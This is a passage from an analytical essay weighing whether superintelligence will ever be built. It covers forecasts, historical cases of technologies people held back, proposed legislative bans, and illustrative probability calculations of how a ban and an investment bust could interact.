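Today's language models may not lead to human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, argues that they can't, because they learn mostly from text. A child learns how the world works by watching it and acting in it, and LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model is trained on. He favours systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, and left Meta to start a company that builds them.

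The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest version of this view, because a system that only repeated patterns from its training text should do badly at games with unfamiliar rules. The results don't show that a language model could run a laboratory or repair a boiler. LeCun could still be right that the current approach will stall, but he expects a different approach to succeed. So his objection is mainly a reason to expect superintelligence later, after investors in language models have lost a lot of money.

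In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) also doubts that today's chips and models are the right technology for reproducing what a brain does. Donovan, a longtime supporter of fusion energy, recognises the promise that a revolution is one more round of investment away, and warns that such promises take money from the hardest engineering problems. The essay's description of language models as "bad at math" is clearly out of date.

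Fusion power shows that a working example in nature and a strong incentive don't guarantee success within a lifetime. The Sun proves that fusion works, much as the brain proves that intelligence does, and a cheap, clean source of power would be worth a fortune. Scientists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. Unlike a fusion reactor that almost works, however, unfinished versions of AI already earn money.

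Each increase in scale may also bring less improvement than the last. Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, expects growth to slow as developers run short of electricity, money and good human-written data, and as models train increasingly on text that other models wrote. These limits are real, but the paper doesn't measure how much they have slowed progress, and the newest models on its chart of training compute are several generations old.

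Shrinking returns could be a serious problem. If a model's error rate fell by a tenth with each tenfold increase in training compute, halving the errors would take almost four million times as much compute. But even a small fall in errors can be very valuable when an agent has to finish a long job. Developers can also get around the shortage of human-written data, though mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

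Progress could also slow near the human level. Much of what models learn comes from people, and imitating experts doesn't obviously teach a model to surpass them. But in 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Go has a clear winner and perfectly known rules, so the same method may not work for most jobs.

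Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so quickly that even a superb forecaster can't predict the weather on a particular day months ahead. Donovan adds that a superintelligence would still need accurate knowledge of the world, which requires observations and instruments. AI might therefore far surpass people in chip design and mathematics but only slightly in predicting elections. Whether that counts as superintelligence depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all intellectual work".

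These objections make early success less likely, but most of them concern current methods or the pace of progress. The effort would fail permanently only if every workable method stayed out of reach.

### What the forecasts measure

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, their median estimate for the year was 2050. The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

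Combining these answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. A constant chance of about 2% a year would produce almost exactly those figures, even if AGI were certain to be achievable. The experts may therefore think that AGI is difficult but possible. The figures are also consistent with experts expecting the yearly chance to rise while thinking that AGI might never work. The institute says that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

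Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner, but the site's questions set easier tests, which an AI could pass and still be worse at law than a good lawyer. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system has to pass a version of the Turing test (seeming human in conversation), do well on two written exams and learn an old video game. They expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system has to pass a longer Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write working programs and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

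Only the AI Futures Project's model extends to superintelligence. It first estimates when AI could replace all of a leading developer's programmers, which the group has put at around 2030, and then simulates how quickly automated research would lead to further advances. In the model, an AI is superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition partly answers Donovan's complaint that nobody knows how to measure superintelligence, although these leads would be hard to measure in practice.

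The AGI forecasts are therefore closer to an upper limit on the chance of superintelligence than to an estimate of it, unless someone builds a system that meets the definition of superintelligence without first meeting the definition of AGI. For example, if AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and superintelligence would follow by then in three-quarters of those cases, the chance of superintelligence by 2100 is 60%. The panel didn't estimate how likely superintelligence is to follow AGI by then.

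### Valuable technologies that people held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks that people overestimate how strongly economic incentives push technology forward. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering.

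Human reproductive cloning is the best-known case. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many people assumed that humans would be next. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that the technology magazine WIRED routinely argued between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future. The argument was that if the American government refused to fund the research, a private "rogue lab" or China would do it. Developers now say much the same about AI. About 25 years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby.

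This restraint didn't need a global treaty. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) recounts that France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding ban in 2001. The talks failed because some countries also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, while others wanted to protect it. In 2005 the UN adopted a vague, non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. But many countries passed their own bans, and people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agreed that cloning was too dangerous to the mother and child to attempt.

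The incentive to clone people was also weak. If 10,000 couples a year each paid $100,000 for a cloned child, the industry would earn $1 billion a year, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at their latest rates. Most infertile couples have other options. A government that wanted an army of talented clones would have to wait about 20 years for them to grow up. So although cloning shows that "somebody will do it anyway" can be wrong, it is weak evidence that people would give up something as valuable as superintelligence.

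Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, could be worth much more. One method is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have nevertheless blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown it to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. But the taboo on discussing it was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold in two years.

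Researchers could have tested covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, in what are called human challenge trials. AI Impacts thinks this might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics committees were a large part of the reason this didn't happen. A committee is blamed if it approves a trial that kills somebody, but gets little credit for approving one that saves lives. A government agency that had to approve advanced AI might be cautious for the same reason.

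In both cases, the people who could have acted would have kept little of the benefit. A company that cooled the climate, for example, could not charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier to capture.

| Technology | Estimated value of going ahead | Could the developer keep much of it? | What held people back |
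|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Probably small | Some, through fees | National bans and medical danger |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year | Very little | Opposition from scientists and campaigners |
| Covid challenge trials | Billions or trillions of dollars, and many lives | Some | Medical ethics and regulators |
| Superintelligence | Possibly far more than any of these | A lot, if it stayed under control | So far, only short delays |

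Biological weapons are a closer match for the military motive. Most countries have joined a 1972 treaty that bans them, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme despite signing it. AI Impacts calls this the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider wrong. A state that expected superintelligence to decide a war would have a stronger reason to cheat than the Soviet Union did, because biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people.

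Grace offers a reply that doesn't depend on capturing value, arguing that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them, so there is no deep economic incentive to build it. People might still build it by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger. The incentive depends on what developers believe, and a convincing demonstration that they couldn't control superintelligence could remove much of it without changing the technology or the law.

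AI Impacts chose its cases because people had held back, so the cases can't show how often restraint succeeds, but they do show that it can last for decades. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading, because before something is invented, nobody has the designs or skills to make it. A ban on superintelligence would have this advantage only until someone built it.

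### Whether governments might ban it

Legislators in two countries have proposed bans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, and some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department wrote safety rules.

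Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But Trump could veto it, and many Democrats may not support a permanent ban. The November votes against data centres were also not clearly votes against superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that people also objected to noise and higher electricity bills.

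In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8 to ban superintelligence at home and make the government seek an international ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such bans, calls it the first such bill in the world. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

A ban in one country would mostly move the work elsewhere. The American bill therefore also calls for international agreements, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The models of rivalry described earlier suggest that such an agreement is possible if both sides fear disaster enough. Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive.

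Enforcement would become harder over time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer five years from now would need about 1/240 of the compute to match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations. The bill lets the new department's head adjust the threshold every year, but inspectors would have to check ever smaller data centres. AI Impacts points out that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Countries could also tolerate missing an occasional illegal reactor, but a single superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.

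Many people who want a ban don't want it to be permanent. An October 2025 statement, whose signatories include Bengio and Hinton, calls for a prohibition that governments would lift only after broad scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and controllable, and with strong public support. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. In an American poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% took a similar view. If those conditions were met, the prohibition would only delay superintelligence.

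### How a ban and a bust could combine

An example with invented numbers shows why a delay might affect whether anyone ever succeeds. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence is feasible and, if it is, a 5% chance each year that somebody builds it. The chance of success within 50 years is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) = 74%

If a bust lowers the yearly chance to 1% for the first ten years, the result is 71%. With unlimited time, the chance is 80% either way, so the bust causes only a delay.

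Now suppose that each year there is also a 3% chance that governments impose a lasting and effective worldwide ban. Development and the ban are then in a race, and whichever comes first decides the outcome:

eventual success = 0.8 × 5 / (5 + 3) = 50%

If the slow decade comes first, developers have only a 1% chance of success each year during it, while the chance of a ban stays at 3% a year. If superintelligence is feasible, they have about an 8% chance of succeeding within the decade and a 66% chance of reaching its end with neither superintelligence nor a ban. From there, they have a five-in-eight chance of eventual success, which adds another 42 percentage points. The total is 50% if superintelligence is feasible and 40% overall. The bust therefore lowers the chance of eventual success by ten percentage points, whereas it made no difference when a ban was not possible.

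| Yearly chance of a lasting ban | Eventual success without a bust | Eventual success after a slow decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 67% | 62% |
| 3% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |

A bust could also change the chance of a ban. If voters who had lost their savings turned against AI and the chance of a ban doubled to 6% a year during the slow decade, the chance of eventual success would fall to 30%. But people might stop worrying about superintelligence once progress slowed and the companies looked weak. If there were no chance of a ban during that decade, the chance of eventual success would rise to 53%, slightly higher than without a bust, because ten years in which governments might otherwise have acted would have passed.

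The results are just as sensitive to the chance of success. If it were 2% a year, close to what the expert panel's answers imply for AGI, and the chance of a ban were 3%, the probability of eventual success would be 32% even without a bust.

It also matters whether a ban lasts. Suppose that any ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, so it lasts 50 years on average, and that developers start again when it collapses. The chance of eventual success then returns to 80%, because no ban is permanent, although success could take a century or more. This is close to what Bostrom's conjecture predicts. A ban can prevent superintelligence permanently only if governments keep renewing it while the technology gets cheaper, or if people lose interest in building it.

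Repeated failure should also make people less confident that superintelligence is feasible. In the example without a ban, 50 years of full effort without success would lower the chance that it is feasible from 80% to 24%. Ten years of full effort would lower it to 71%, but ten years at the slower pace would lower it only to 78%. Investors who gave up after a decade of slower research would therefore have learned very little about whether superintelligence can be built.
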